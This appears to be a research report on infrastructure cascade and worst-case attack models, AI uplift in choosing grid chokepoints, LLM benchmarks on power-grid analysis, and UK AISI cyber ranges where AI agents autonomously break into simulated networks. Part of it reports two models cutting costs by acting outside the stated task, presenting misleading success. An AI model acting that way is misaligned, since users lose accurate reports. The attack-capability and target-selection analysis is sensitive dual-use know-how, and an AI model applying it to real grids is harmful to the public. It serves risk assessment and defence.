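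This seems the better reading. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a smaller incident in Rome in 2004, when a burst pipe flooded a telecommunications site. The local electricity distributor lost remote monitoring and control, but the paper's list of effects doesn't include a power cut. The Iberian blackout is also consistent with this reading. Mobile networks there failed after the grid did, so their failure could have slowed the recovery but not widened the blackout.

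### Connection-based and flow-based results compared

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether connections alone are a good guide to the vulnerability of a single power grid. Two earlier studies, both of which had attracted attention from government and the press, had used similar data on the American grid but reached opposite conclusions about which substations mattered most.

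Hines and colleagues simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test grid. They measured the damage from each by the average distance between nodes, the share of generators that a typical node could no longer reach, and the size of the blackout in a flow-based model. The first two measures used only the map of the grid's connections.

Averaged over many simulations, the three measures showed similar trends, but they matched poorly on individual cases. Across all simulations of the 40 areas, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.477, so one accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the other. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. The measures also disagreed about which type of attack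 was the most damaging.

Comparing the two models can't show how closely the flow-based one matches a real grid, because it is also a simplification. But there is little reason to think that a model that leaves out the physics of electricity is more accurate, and Hines and colleagues conclude that modelling only a grid's connections can be misleading.

### When more coupling lowers the risk

In Buldyrev's model, a link between networks can only spread failures. Real communications links also let operators see that a power line is overloaded and reduce demand or generation before it disconnects. Korkali and colleagues added this benefit to a flow-based model. They removed 5% of the grid's nodes at random and varied the share of nodes that had a communications link. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations and counted how often the grid still met at least half of demand.

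Korkali and colleagues tried three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks. Under the first, communications equipment never lost power, and more coupling always made the grid more robust. Under the second, the chance that the equipment failed equalled the share of local demand that had lost supply, to represent batteries that may not cope. More coupling still helped, but by less. More coupling made the grid less robust only under the third, where a communications failure also immediately shut down generation and demand at the same place, which they consider unrealistic. When they ran Buldyrev's model on the same grid, more coupling always made it less robust.

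Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a power station stops when it loses its communications or keeps running without central control. Korkali's assumption that it keeps running is much closer to how engineers design grids.

Korkali and colleagues' simulations each covered at most 30 minutes, so they provide little evidence about restoration, when batteries run down and operators most need to talk to one another. The simulated control centre also calculated the best available response every minute, which real operators may not manage. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation may let a cyberattack reach more of the grid, but they simulated only random failures. They did not include an intruder, who could cause failures by sending false commands over the same links that help operators contain them.

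*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a few connections between two power grids reduce a grid's largest cascades, because the other grid can absorb excess load. With too many connections, large cascades become more frequent, because they spread more easily between the grids and the extra connections add load. Korkali and colleagues found no such optimum between zero and full coupling. The two results don't conflict, because Korkali and colleagues studied a grid coupled to a communications network, which can't absorb the grid's excess load.

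### What incident records show

Because models show only what could happen, researchers in the Netherlands used news reports to build a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world and find out what usually happens. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) drew on more than 2,375 incidents and found that fewer sectors set off cascades than many models suggest, and that cascades caused by mutual dependence were hardly ever reported. The database had grown to over 4,500 events by June 2009 (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*).

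*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades from one sector to another were fairly common, but that they mostly followed a few one-way paths from energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. Summarising such findings, Stergiopoulos and colleagues add that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps down a chain of dependencies. Energy and telecommunications serve almost everyone directly, so a failure in either can affect many sectors in a single step.

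The database probably understates mutual dependence because its records come from news reports. A journalist can easily see that trains stopped because the power failed, but a feedback effect that delayed the grid's recovery may emerge only in an engineering inquiry, if at all. News reports probably also miss many small failures that operators contained, in which case cascades stop early even more often than the records show.

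van Eeten and colleagues argue that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure. That is less convincing as a response to deliberate attacks. The database shows how failures usually develop, while an attacker would try to cause an unusual one. It is also of limited use for choosing targets. Anyone could guess that a power failure affects other services, and a database of sectors doesn't show which part of a grid would cause a large power failure.

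### How engineers validate cascade models

Engineers use contingency analysis, a mature technology, to study the early stages of a failure, and they broadly agree on how much detail it needs. They have not agreed on how much detail is needed to model long cascades, according to *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), by Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

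A cascade model that reproduces one real blackout won't necessarily predict the next, because engineers can often produce a match by adjusting the model's settings. A mismatch doesn't prove the model wrong either, because a tiny difference in load can determine whether a line disconnects, and that one event can change everything after it. Bialek and colleagues note that similar triggers can have different outcomes in the same grid on different days, and that two properly validated tools can produce different sequences of events from the same trigger. Operators' decisions are also hard to model, and utilities rarely release complete data on past cascades.

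The next blackout may also spread in a new way. The models that Hines and Korkali used mainly track overloaded lines, using simplified equations that leave out changes in voltage. Both models would probably have failed to reproduce the Iberian blackout, in which generators disconnected in a cascade.

Because models can't be expected to reproduce real cascades exactly, engineers often compare statistics. They simulate thousands of cascades and check whether small, medium and large ones occur in about the same proportions as in historical records. Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, did this for two simulators. One used simplified flows, and the other also modelled how generators respond from moment to moment. He ran both on a standard test grid with 120 lines, starting from all 7,140 possible pairs of failed lines and an equal number of random triples.

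The simplified simulator came fairly close to the historical pattern for medium and large blackouts. The more detailed one matched it well for small and medium blackouts but produced more very large ones than the historical record shows. Some other simulators in the comparison disconnected far more lines than either. Cotilla-Sanchez doubts that a simulation still means much by the time it disconnects the hundredth line out of 120.

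Two simulators can predict the same frequency of large blackouts but different starting points. Cotilla-Sanchez checks for this by measuring overlap. For each trigger, he divides the number of subsequent failures that both simulators predict by the number that at least one predicts, then averages over all triggers. If one predicts that lines 1, 2 and 3 will fail and the other predicts lines 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Matching the statistics may be enough for a planner deciding how much reserve capacity to buy, but finding chokepoints requires predicting the right locations, which statistics of blackout size don't test.

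### Tests without a certain answer key

If a test asks people to find chokepoints in an invented network, their answers have to be scored with a model because there is no real blackout to compare them with. If AI mainly helped novices analyse connections, the measured uplift might be large when answers were scored with a connection-based model and small or absent when they were scored with a flow-based one. Interdiction models, which calculate the most damaging attack possible with given resources, have the same problem because they also need a model of how the network responds.

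Random marking errors make uplift look smaller. Suppose the marking model wrongly rejects 20% of good answers and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. If the true success rates are 30% without AI and 48% with it, the measured rates will be 38% and about 49%, so an uplift of 18 points will look like 11. Systematic errors can make uplift look larger. An AI system that has learned from published simulations may repeat their mistakes, and if the marking model makes the same mistakes, it will accept them as correct.

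Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring every answer with several cascade models and reporting how closely the scores agree. They could also use only the cases on which the models agree, though this would probably exclude many of the hardest ones. Scoring is most reliable for contingency analysis, but AI can add the least there because engineers already have software for it.

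## What do worst-case attack models assume?

A cascade model predicts what happens after particular parts of a network fail, while an interdiction model searches for the failures that would do the most harm. An interdiction model treats the search as a game between an attacker, who disrupts the network, and an operator, who then limits the damage. Many versions add an earlier stage, in which a defender with a limited budget decides what to protect.

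Planners use worst-case attack models because attackers, unlike storms, can choose where to strike. *What We Do*, from the Center for Infrastructure Defense at the US Naval Postgraduate School, credits Kevin Wood's 1993 work with starting the modern study of these models.

### Interdiction as a game

These models assume that the defender moves first and the attacker sees the result. The attacker then picks the disruption that will leave the operator worst off, allowing for everything the operator can do in response, such as rerouting supplies or cutting off some customers to save the rest. A part that the operator can easily work around is therefore a poor target, even if it looks important on a map.

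The classic paper on these models, *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), argues that ordinary reliability analysis is a poor guide to attacks. Engineers may call a grid robust if it survives any single failure, or if the dangerous combinations of failures are very unlikely by chance, but an attacker can cause an unlikely combination on purpose. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since a network with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Interdiction models use mathematical optimization to find the worst combination without testing each one.

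Brown and colleagues also warn against protecting assets by working down a ranked list, because the best five parts of a network to protect need not include the best four. Similarly, a town with one depot for its emergency vehicles would put it in the centre, but if it could afford two, the best sites might both be outside the centre. On an invented grid, they tested the natural rule of first protecting everything that the worst attack would hit. After the attacker adapted, the grid's costs were almost 28% higher than under the best plan with the same budget.

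*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) applies the three-stage game to data on German hospitals. Before the attack, the defender can arrange for hospitals to help one another, set up backup capacity, or strengthen IT systems. After the attack, the hospitals reschedule treatment as well as they can. The harm score combines delays, unmet demand and recovery time.

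Backup capacity, stronger IT and cooperation together cut the modelled harm to about 15% of its level with no preparation. Alone, backup capacity cut it to 39%, stronger IT to 86%, and cooperation to 93%. A planner who compared the measures one at a time would have missed that adding cooperation to the other two cut the harm from 38% to 15%.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In the standard model, the attacker understands the network perfectly and can predict exactly how the operator will respond. Helfrich and Grass describe full knowledge on both sides as a typical assumption.

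Brown and colleagues thought this assumption was fairly close to the truth. Their group had run about 70 exercises in which teams studied real infrastructure using open sources, and they reported that public information was often enough to plan a devastating attack. Their judgement was about the United States in 2006, but RAND's survey two years earlier had found that the detail needed for an attack was scarce.

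A devastating attack doesn't require a perfect model, however, and even insiders may not have one. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *Methods for Establishing IROLs* (2018), a voluntary guideline on setting operating limits that prevent cascades, warns that the coordinators who oversee large areas of the grid may not clearly understand the limits of individual components. An outsider would presumably understand them less well.

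Some models allow for attackers with incomplete knowledge. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), which concerns intruders in computer networks, compares an attacker who knows the latest defences exactly (the pessimistic case) with one who has only a probabilistic belief about them and one who knows nothing.

A model that assumes the attacker sees every defence also leaves out the value of secrecy. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know about a defence may waste effort on a target that is practically invulnerable.

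Standard models also assume that the attacker wants to maximize the same loss the defender wants to minimize. Real attackers may prefer a ransom or publicity to the greatest possible disruption, and which disruption is "greatest" depends on what the modeller measures. Helfrich, Ciolacu and colleagues (2026) found in *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* that the best preparations can differ depending on whether the aim is to reduce the total loss of service, reduce the loss at its worst point, delay the decline or speed up recovery. By the same logic, the attack that causes the largest total loss may not be the one that takes longest to recover from.

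### Strikes that always succeed

Most of these models assume that any part the attacker strikes fails unless the defender has protected it. They also assume that the strikes come at or near the same time, so the operator has no time to make repairs or raise the alarm between them. These conditions are hard to meet. If an attacker attempts three strikes, each with an independent 50% chance of success, all three succeed only one time in eight.

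Allowing for failure can make the results more alarming, because defences can fail as well as attacks. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (Affar and Medal, 2024) gives a constructed example. A standard model produced a protection plan and predicted that the network would still carry 30 units of flow after the worst attack. When protected parts could fail with some probability, the expected flow under the same plan was only 10 units. A plan designed for imperfect defences spread protection more widely and kept nearly 20. One small example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that assuming perfect protection can make a network look much safer than it is.

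### Why the result is an upper bound

Brown and colleagues call their assumptions about the attacker "strong but prudent". A real attacker who knows less or makes mistakes will do no more harm than the model predicts, so the prediction is an upper bound on the harm from a given number of strikes.

A forecast would also need the probability of an attack, how well the attackers would choose targets, and how many of their strikes would succeed. A standard interdiction model includes none of these. Its result is like the maximum payout on an insurance policy, which the insurer needs to know but would be a very poor estimate of next year's claims.

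The bound is still useful because it limits the possible uplift. Suppose, in an invented example, that the worst possible loss of three parts would cut off 40% of demand. Someone without AI typically picks three parts whose loss would cut off 10%, and with AI the same person picks three that would cut off 15%, so the uplift is 5 percentage points. The interdiction model alone doesn't measure that uplift, but any AI system could add at most 30 points, the 40% bound minus the 10% baseline. If the baseline were 35%, AI could add at most 5 points.

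The bound depends on the model being right, and several common simplifications can make it too low. Models often assume that protection always works and that operators respond ideally, but real operators may be slower or make mistakes. Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019) write in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* that interdiction research has largely ignored cascades. The hospital model also leaves out IT failures that spread from one system to another. Modellers can add cascades, but the bound then depends on a cascade model that engineers can't fully validate.

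The defender also has to guess how many strikes an attacker could make. Brown and colleagues recommend running the model for a range of numbers. A bound calculated for three strikes may not hold for an attacker who can make six.

### The case for credible interdiction

Many of the combinations that interdiction models find are unlikely to fail together. Sundar and colleagues therefore modeled two restricted attackers. One could attack only power lines within a certain area, and the other could attack only lines that were connected to one another. The researchers compared both with an unrestricted attacker on two standard test grids.

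An unrestricted attacker can always do at least as much harm as a restricted one, because every restricted attack is still available. On the smaller grid, the restrictions made no difference when the attacker could remove two lines, but with six, the unrestricted attacker cut off about 45% more demand than the restricted one. On the larger grid, the unrestricted attacker did up to about twice as much harm. The paper also describes this as almost 200% more, but its own figures show about 100% more. A planner who used only the unrestricted model could therefore spend a lot of money preparing for damage that no storm or local group of attackers could cause.

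Sundar and colleagues report that NERC's guideline recognises the value of interdiction models but stresses that planners should restrict them to credible combinations of losses. They note that the guideline doesn't formally define "credible". It does say that a secure grid should withstand a set of credible combinations, and it suggests that coordinators consider combinations that are more likely to occur, for example based on past experience, or more likely to cause a cascade.

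Brown and colleagues, by contrast, argue that civilian planners should prepare for what an enemy could do, because they have little experience judging what it is likely to do.

The disagreement arises partly because the two sources address different decisions. NERC's guideline covers how hard to run a grid from day to day. Guarding against every conceivable combination of failures would mean carrying less power or even cutting off customers in advance, so some limit is unavoidable. Brown and colleagues are mainly concerned with what to protect. For that purpose, past experience is a reasonable guide to storms and equipment faults but a weak guide to attackers, who may choose a combination because nobody has prepared for it.

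The restrictions should therefore fit the attacker. A limit on distance suits a storm or a single team on the ground, but it may not suit an intruder who can reach distant equipment through a computer network. The ERO Enterprise's *Cyber-Informed Transmission Planning* (2023), a white paper from NERC and its regional partners, recommends that planners study coordinated cyberattacks on many smaller assets. It notes that engineers design the grid to withstand the loss of only one or two elements at a time. The planning standard then in force covered cyber risks only as extreme events, and planners didn't have to fix the problems they found. A combination of failures that seems far-fetched now may become credible if attackers gain new abilities.

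### Which assumptions AI could make more realistic

For a fixed number of strikes, AI can't raise the upper bound, because the attacker in the model already knows everything. It could bring real attackers closer to that bound, by an amount that depends on what they lack.

AI seems most likely to help people understand methods, such as what an interdiction model is, which questions it can be used to answer and how to interpret the result. Researchers have published this material for decades, and a language model can explain it to someone who would never have found or understood the papers.

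Knowledge of a particular network includes which parts exist, what each can carry and how the operator is running them that day. AI could gather scattered public documents faster than a person could, but it can't retrieve a fact that nobody has published. It could fill the gaps with plausible guesses, but the resulting model might be convincing and wrong. Even an accurate model goes out of date. NERC's guideline describes how coordinators revise their studies as demand, generation and planned outages change.

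Attackers would also need to check their results, which a novice may not realise. Grid software sometimes fails to find a solution, and NERC warns engineers not to assume that this means the grid would collapse, because the cause may be a numerical problem in the software. AI could probably help with that kind of check, and it could repeat an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. But operators can also compare a model with measurements from their own grid, which an outsider usually can't do.

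Worst-case models assume that every strike succeeds and that all the strikes happen at once. These assumptions concern the attacker's ability to act, which is a separate problem from choosing targets. AI might also help attackers break into computer systems. If it let one group carry out more intrusions at once, the number of strikes would increase and planners would need a higher bound.

An invented example shows how much the missing pieces matter. Suppose an attack requires all four, and an outsider has a 20% chance of knowing the methods, 10% of knowing the network well enough, 50% of checking the results properly and 10% of being able to act. If these chances are independent, the outsider has a 0.1% chance of having all four. An AI system that supplied only the methods, with certainty, would raise that to 0.5%, which is five times higher but a gain of less than half a percentage point.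 For an insider with the same 20% chance of knowing the methods but a 90% chance of having each of the other three, the same help would raise the chance from about 15% to 73%.

Real attacks can partly succeed. Rough knowledge of the network might be enough to make a harmful choice, though not the worst one, so the outsider's chance of causing some disruption could be much higher than 0.5%.

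## How well do language models analyse infrastructure networks?

Engineers have begun to test language models on the ordinary work of planning and running power grids, such as calculating flows, setting up optimization problems and checking which outages a grid can survive. An attacker choosing a target would need some of the same skills, so the results are indirect evidence of what AI could contribute to an attack. However, the studies did not look at attacks, and they measured the models' capability rather than uplift.

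Language models' scores range from zero to nearly perfect. Models do well when somebody has stated the problem exactly and ordinary software does the arithmetic, but much worse when they have to decide what to calculate or where to look.

### Calculating power flows

Language models are unreliable at calculating how power flows through a grid when they work without software. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three models on a grid with only three buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 5% of the correct answer in 27 of 50 cases. Changing the format of the task tripled its average error.

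Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, tested newer models on larger grids. They randomly altered standard test grids so that the models couldn't recall published answers. Without software tools, GPT-5.5's estimate of the power flow on a typical line was off by about 3 megawatts on a 14-bus grid and 99 megawatts on a 118-bus grid. When it could use standard grid software, its average error was below 0.003 megawatts on both.

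Rojas and colleagues point out that this accuracy is expected, because the software did the calculation. The test shows that the models could run the software and report its results accurately. Tests of unaided arithmetic are therefore a poor measure of what someone could do with a current AI agent, which can use the same software that an engineer uses.

In a test on scheduling electric car charging, an AI agent matched the optimization software's results on all 20 days, but took about 30 seconds while the software alone took less than one. However, the agent let the user ask in plain language, which matters most to someone who doesn't know the software.

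### Turning written problems into models

Software can solve only the problem it is given, and translating a written description into variables, an objective and constraints takes skill. Interdiction models also depend on this translation.

In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 561 such tasks from fields including logistics, manufacturing and health. Each model wrote a program, and the researchers compared the program's answer with a verified one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 91% of tasks, GPT-5.5 on 80% and the weakest model on 37%. Accuracy depended as much on the type of problem as on the model. Across all 11 models, it was 94% on tasks that split into independent parts and 27% on five tasks that called for an advanced technique.

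Some of the errors would be hard for a novice to notice, because the program ran and the optimization software reported its answer as optimal. The software reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of the 6,171 programs the language models wrote, but 338 of those solutions (about 7%) were wrong. In these cases the software had correctly solved the formulation it was given, but that formulation misrepresented the problem, for example by leaving out a constraint. *NLData2Opt* (2026) also found that more programs ran than gave the right answer.

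The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists best reported scores of 97% on simple problems, 57% on industrial ones and 31% on retail problems with many interacting constraints. It also reports that between 15% and 54% of the annotations in such benchmarks contain errors. It calls the scores optimistic upper bounds, but they could also be too low, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is faulty. If 54% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 46%. The 31% is more trustworthy because people checked the answers to the retail problems by hand.

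The most relevant benchmark for power grids is in *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Power engineers wrote its 121 cases, which concern optimal power flow, the problem of meeting demand as cheaply as possible without exceeding the grid's limits. In each case, the language model has to change a standard model of the problem. Some cases give the exact change, such as a 10% increase in demand at one bus. Others only describe a situation. For example, if a heatwave may make power lines sag, the language model has to work out that the lines can safely carry less power.

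| What the request required | Cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Changing numbers that the request stated | 36 | 94% |
| Changing the model's structure, with the numbers stated | 29 | 38% |
| Inferring which numbers to change | 30 | 7% |
| Inferring the numbers and changing the structure | 26 | 0% |

No model averaged more than 37% across all the cases. Most could usually identify which part of the structure needed to change, but often failed to write working code for the change. When Shen and colleagues gave two of the models extra reference material, both solved about a quarter of the cases that required inference, including the kind no model had solved before. This suggests that the models had failed partly because they lacked specialist conventions, which a user could supply.

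The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are now well behind the best available, so current models would probably score higher. The difference in scores between exact and vague requests may matter more than the scores themselves. Grid planners can usually supply exact numbers, but an outsider would often have to infer them, so the bottom half of the table is closer to an outsider's situation.

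### Finding critical outages on an invented grid

Analysing an infrastructure network involves choosing which failures to examine, as well as setting up a model of the network. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) tested how well language models choose. The study, from the University of Sarajevo and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro access to grid software and a 200-bus grid, which was invented to avoid publishing the weaknesses of a real one. Each model attempted three tasks once, making 12 runs in total.

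In one task, four models had to find the single-line outages that would cause the most trouble. All four agreed on the most expensive outage, which raised the cost of running the grid by 21.6%. More serious outages leave no way to run the grid within its limits, which engineers treat as a warning of a possible blackout. There were two such outages. Three models found the first, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it, and all four missed the second.

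Konjicija and Peleš report that the models struggled to decide how to search for the "most critical lines". The models also prioritised cost, apparently because the instructions mentioned it first. An engineer would know that a possible blackout matters more.

The paper describes Sonnet's failure to find any unworkable outage as the only significant shortcoming. All four missing the same outage seems at least as serious, because a user who compared their answers would have seen no disagreement about it to investigate. Conventional methods would probably have caught it, since the grid has so few lines and transformers (246) that routine contingency analysis could test each in turn. Konjicija and Peleš say that a broader sweep would have found it.

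Another task was a trick question that asked the models to reduce generation costs by adjusting the output of the running generators, when no adjustment could lower the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported no improvement. The other two models cut costs by more than a third, but only by changing which generators were running, which wasn't the task. They could do this because the grid had a lot of spare generation running, which operators normally keep for emergencies. A user who looked only at the cost would have thought these two models did best.

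The last task was to check whether the grid could cope with a range of wind conditions. All four models correctly found that it could and named the same bus as the most affected. A planner would also want to know about the 15 buses with similar problems, which only GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 listed.

The runs took between 12 seconds and about ten minutes. Konjicija and Peleš call their results "very preliminary". They ran each model only once on each task, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. It is better evidence that models can do this kind of analysis than of which model does it best.

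*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) proposes a fuller way to score such searches. In its pilot, agents had a limited number of checks to find the most harmful pairs of outages on versions of a 39-bus test grid. A hidden evaluator recalculated the results, and the benchmark also recorded how the agents used their checks and whether they backed their reports with evidence. The agents differed on these measures as well as on whether they found the worst pairs. Such scoring can distinguish an agent that searched thoroughly from one that stopped early and was right by luck.

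Larger grids make the search harder. Rojas and colleagues gave an agent 39 grid cases, nearly all of them with faults such as overloaded lines or abnormal voltages, and asked it to bring each grid back within its limits. It succeeded in 8 of 13 cases on a 14-bus grid, 6 of 13 on a 30-bus grid and 3 of 13 on a 57-bus grid. On the larger grids it often ran out of steps. The same model with one attempt and no software succeeded in only 3 of the 39 cases, so being able to test an idea and try again made a large difference. The agent used GPT-4o, which is very old by current standards. A newer model would probably manage larger grids, but a national grid has far more than 57 buses.

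### Predicting how large a cascade will become

None of the tests described so far involved cascades. In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) used AI to predict, from the first four steps of a cascade, whether it would end up disabling 1–10%, 10–30%, 30–60% or more than 60% of a power grid's lines. They simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two standard test grids, with 118 and 300 buses. Each cascade began with two failed lines and continued as other lines became overloaded.

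Biswas and Naeini trained a small language model for the task and combined it with a neural network that had information about which lines were connected. They compared this hybrid with simpler methods using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the smaller grid, the hybrid scored 0.94, the same as a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and uses no language model. On the larger grid, the hybrid scored 0.92 and the random forest 0.79. The neural network alone scored 0.90, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the random forest didn't depend on the language model.

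The largest cascades on the larger grid were the hardest to recognise. The hybrid identified 79% of the cascades that disabled more than 60% of the lines, and about 18% of its predictions of such a cascade were wrong. When it observed eight steps instead of four, it identified 90%.

Accuracy fell on an unfamiliar grid. After training only on labelled cascades from the smaller grid, the hybrid correctly categorised 72% of cascades on the larger grid, and the random forest 68%. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. With 1,000 labelled examples from the larger grid, the hybrid reached 83%. An outsider would struggle to get such examples for a real grid, but could simulate them with an accurate model of it.

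The scores on the smaller grid may also be somewhat inflated. It has 186 lines, so there are only 17,205 possible pairs of initial failures, and many of the 30,000 cascades must have started from the same pair as another cascade. If near-duplicates appeared in both the training and the test data, memorisation could explain part of the scores. More importantly, the same simulator produced the training and test data. A high score shows that the AI can imitate this simulator, which tracks only overloaded lines, but doesn't show that it can predict a real cascade.

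This method is also much more useful to a grid operator than to an attacker. It needs the power flow on every line after each of the first four steps, which an operator can measure and an outsider normally can't. It estimates how far a cascade already under way will spread. Finding a starting point is a different task, which Biswas and Naeini did not test.

### Mapping dependencies for defence

The work closest to finding chokepoints across several networks is defensive. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Department of Energy officials say AI is helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Argonne National Laboratory, one of the department's research centres, specialises in such dependencies. Its *infrastructure resilience* page describes analyses of how disruption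 in one sector affects others, from electricity and transport to finance and manufacturing. These analyses cover a much wider range of sectors than any of the grid benchmarks.

The officials' statement is good evidence that defenders find AI useful for this work, but it doesn't measure how many dependencies AI finds or how many it gets wrong. The Department of Energy has published figures for a different defensive use. *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the department's programme to develop AI for energy security, including a project that uses language models to help grid operators notice and locate cyberattacks. The department reports that this project detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy and has cut the time to process system data from two months to a few hours. The next phase will study hallucinations, because invented information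 could hide a real attack or raise a false alarm.

Hallucinations would be a problem for dependency maps too. If AI invents a link between a pumping station and a substation, a water company might pay to protect against a failure that can't happen. The company can check the link against its records or ask the engineer who runs the station, while an attacker has fewer ways to check. Each company knows mainly its own network, though, so even defenders may not know all the links between sectors, and AI may be most useful to them for finding those links.

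### Linked sectors, imperfect data and human users

The engineering tests described here each covered a single sector, so they don't show how well AI would trace a failure from a power grid to a phone network and back. An AI system might analyse each network well and still miss a loop between them, because finding it requires knowing which phone mast depends on which substation, how long the mast's batteries last, and what the grid's operators can still do without the mast.

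Most of the tests also gave the models complete and correct data. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions. Its 300 questions about power systems required models to find and connect evidence scattered across different kinds of data, and the best model scored 74.2%. Wang and colleagues note that real operational data are confidential, so an outsider's evidence would have gaps. Errors can also accumulate. If an analysis depends on ten facts and a model gets each right 95% of the time, independently, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Some errors may not matter, but the user won't necessarily know which ones do.

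However, newer models outperform all of those tested here, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do with clean data. It is unknown how much the scores overstate performance with incomplete or wrong data.

No infrastructure study compared people who had AI with similar people who didn't, as RAND's trial of cyberattacks did. That comparison could matter because, in the Oak Ridge task, the benefit of AI would depend on who used it. A power engineer with ordinary software could test every line and find both unworkable outages, so AI would add nothing except perhaps speed, and could cause the engineer to miss one by trusting its shorter list. Someone with only a search engine would probably find neither outage, but would probably find one with AI.

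A person using a model could score higher than the model does alone. An engineer who saw that the search was incomplete could tell the model to continue, and would then probably find the outage that all four models missed, whereas a novice would be more likely to accept the first list.

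## What do industrial cyber tests and real intrusions show?

In 2026, AI models' scores rose very fast on tests of breaking into computers and controlling industrial equipment. Early in the year, the best models completed one or two of the seven steps in a simulated industrial attack. By December, two models could break into a fairly well-protected simulated company without human help.

### The British cyber ranges

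A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers can test attacks safely. The British AI Security Institute has built several for testing AI agents. In one, The Last Ones, the agent attempts a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In another, Cooling Tower, it attempts a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the company network, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill, so an unskilled attacker could do somewhat better by paying for more tokens. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than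 three.

Within months, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed the company attack in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The jump on the industrial range is less surprising given that a long attack fails if any step fails. Suppose the seven steps are equally hard and must be done in order. A model with a 57% chance of success at each step would complete 1.3 steps on average and finish the attack about 2% of the time, while a model with an 84% chance would finish about 30% of the time. The real steps are probably not equally hard, but the example shows why a score near zero on a long attack is weak evidence that the next model will also fail.

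With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at a 30% rate, an attacker who could keep trying would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But an operator who noticed the first attempt would presumably try to prevent the other four, and nobody was doing that on the range.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office and research network of a fictional company and, despite its name, includes no industrial equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the research systems and given no other guidance.

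Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This suggests a true success rate above about 74% under these conditions. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refers to a faster run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier ranges.

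The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get from the public versions. Safeguards offer less protection once similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI found that one such model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy result by about the middle of 2027.

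The range also had a configuration mistake that let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result shows that the models can exploit an accidental weakness, but not that they would have got in without one. Real networks have accidental weaknesses too, so the mistake weakens the test as evidence about well-run networks more than about typical ones.

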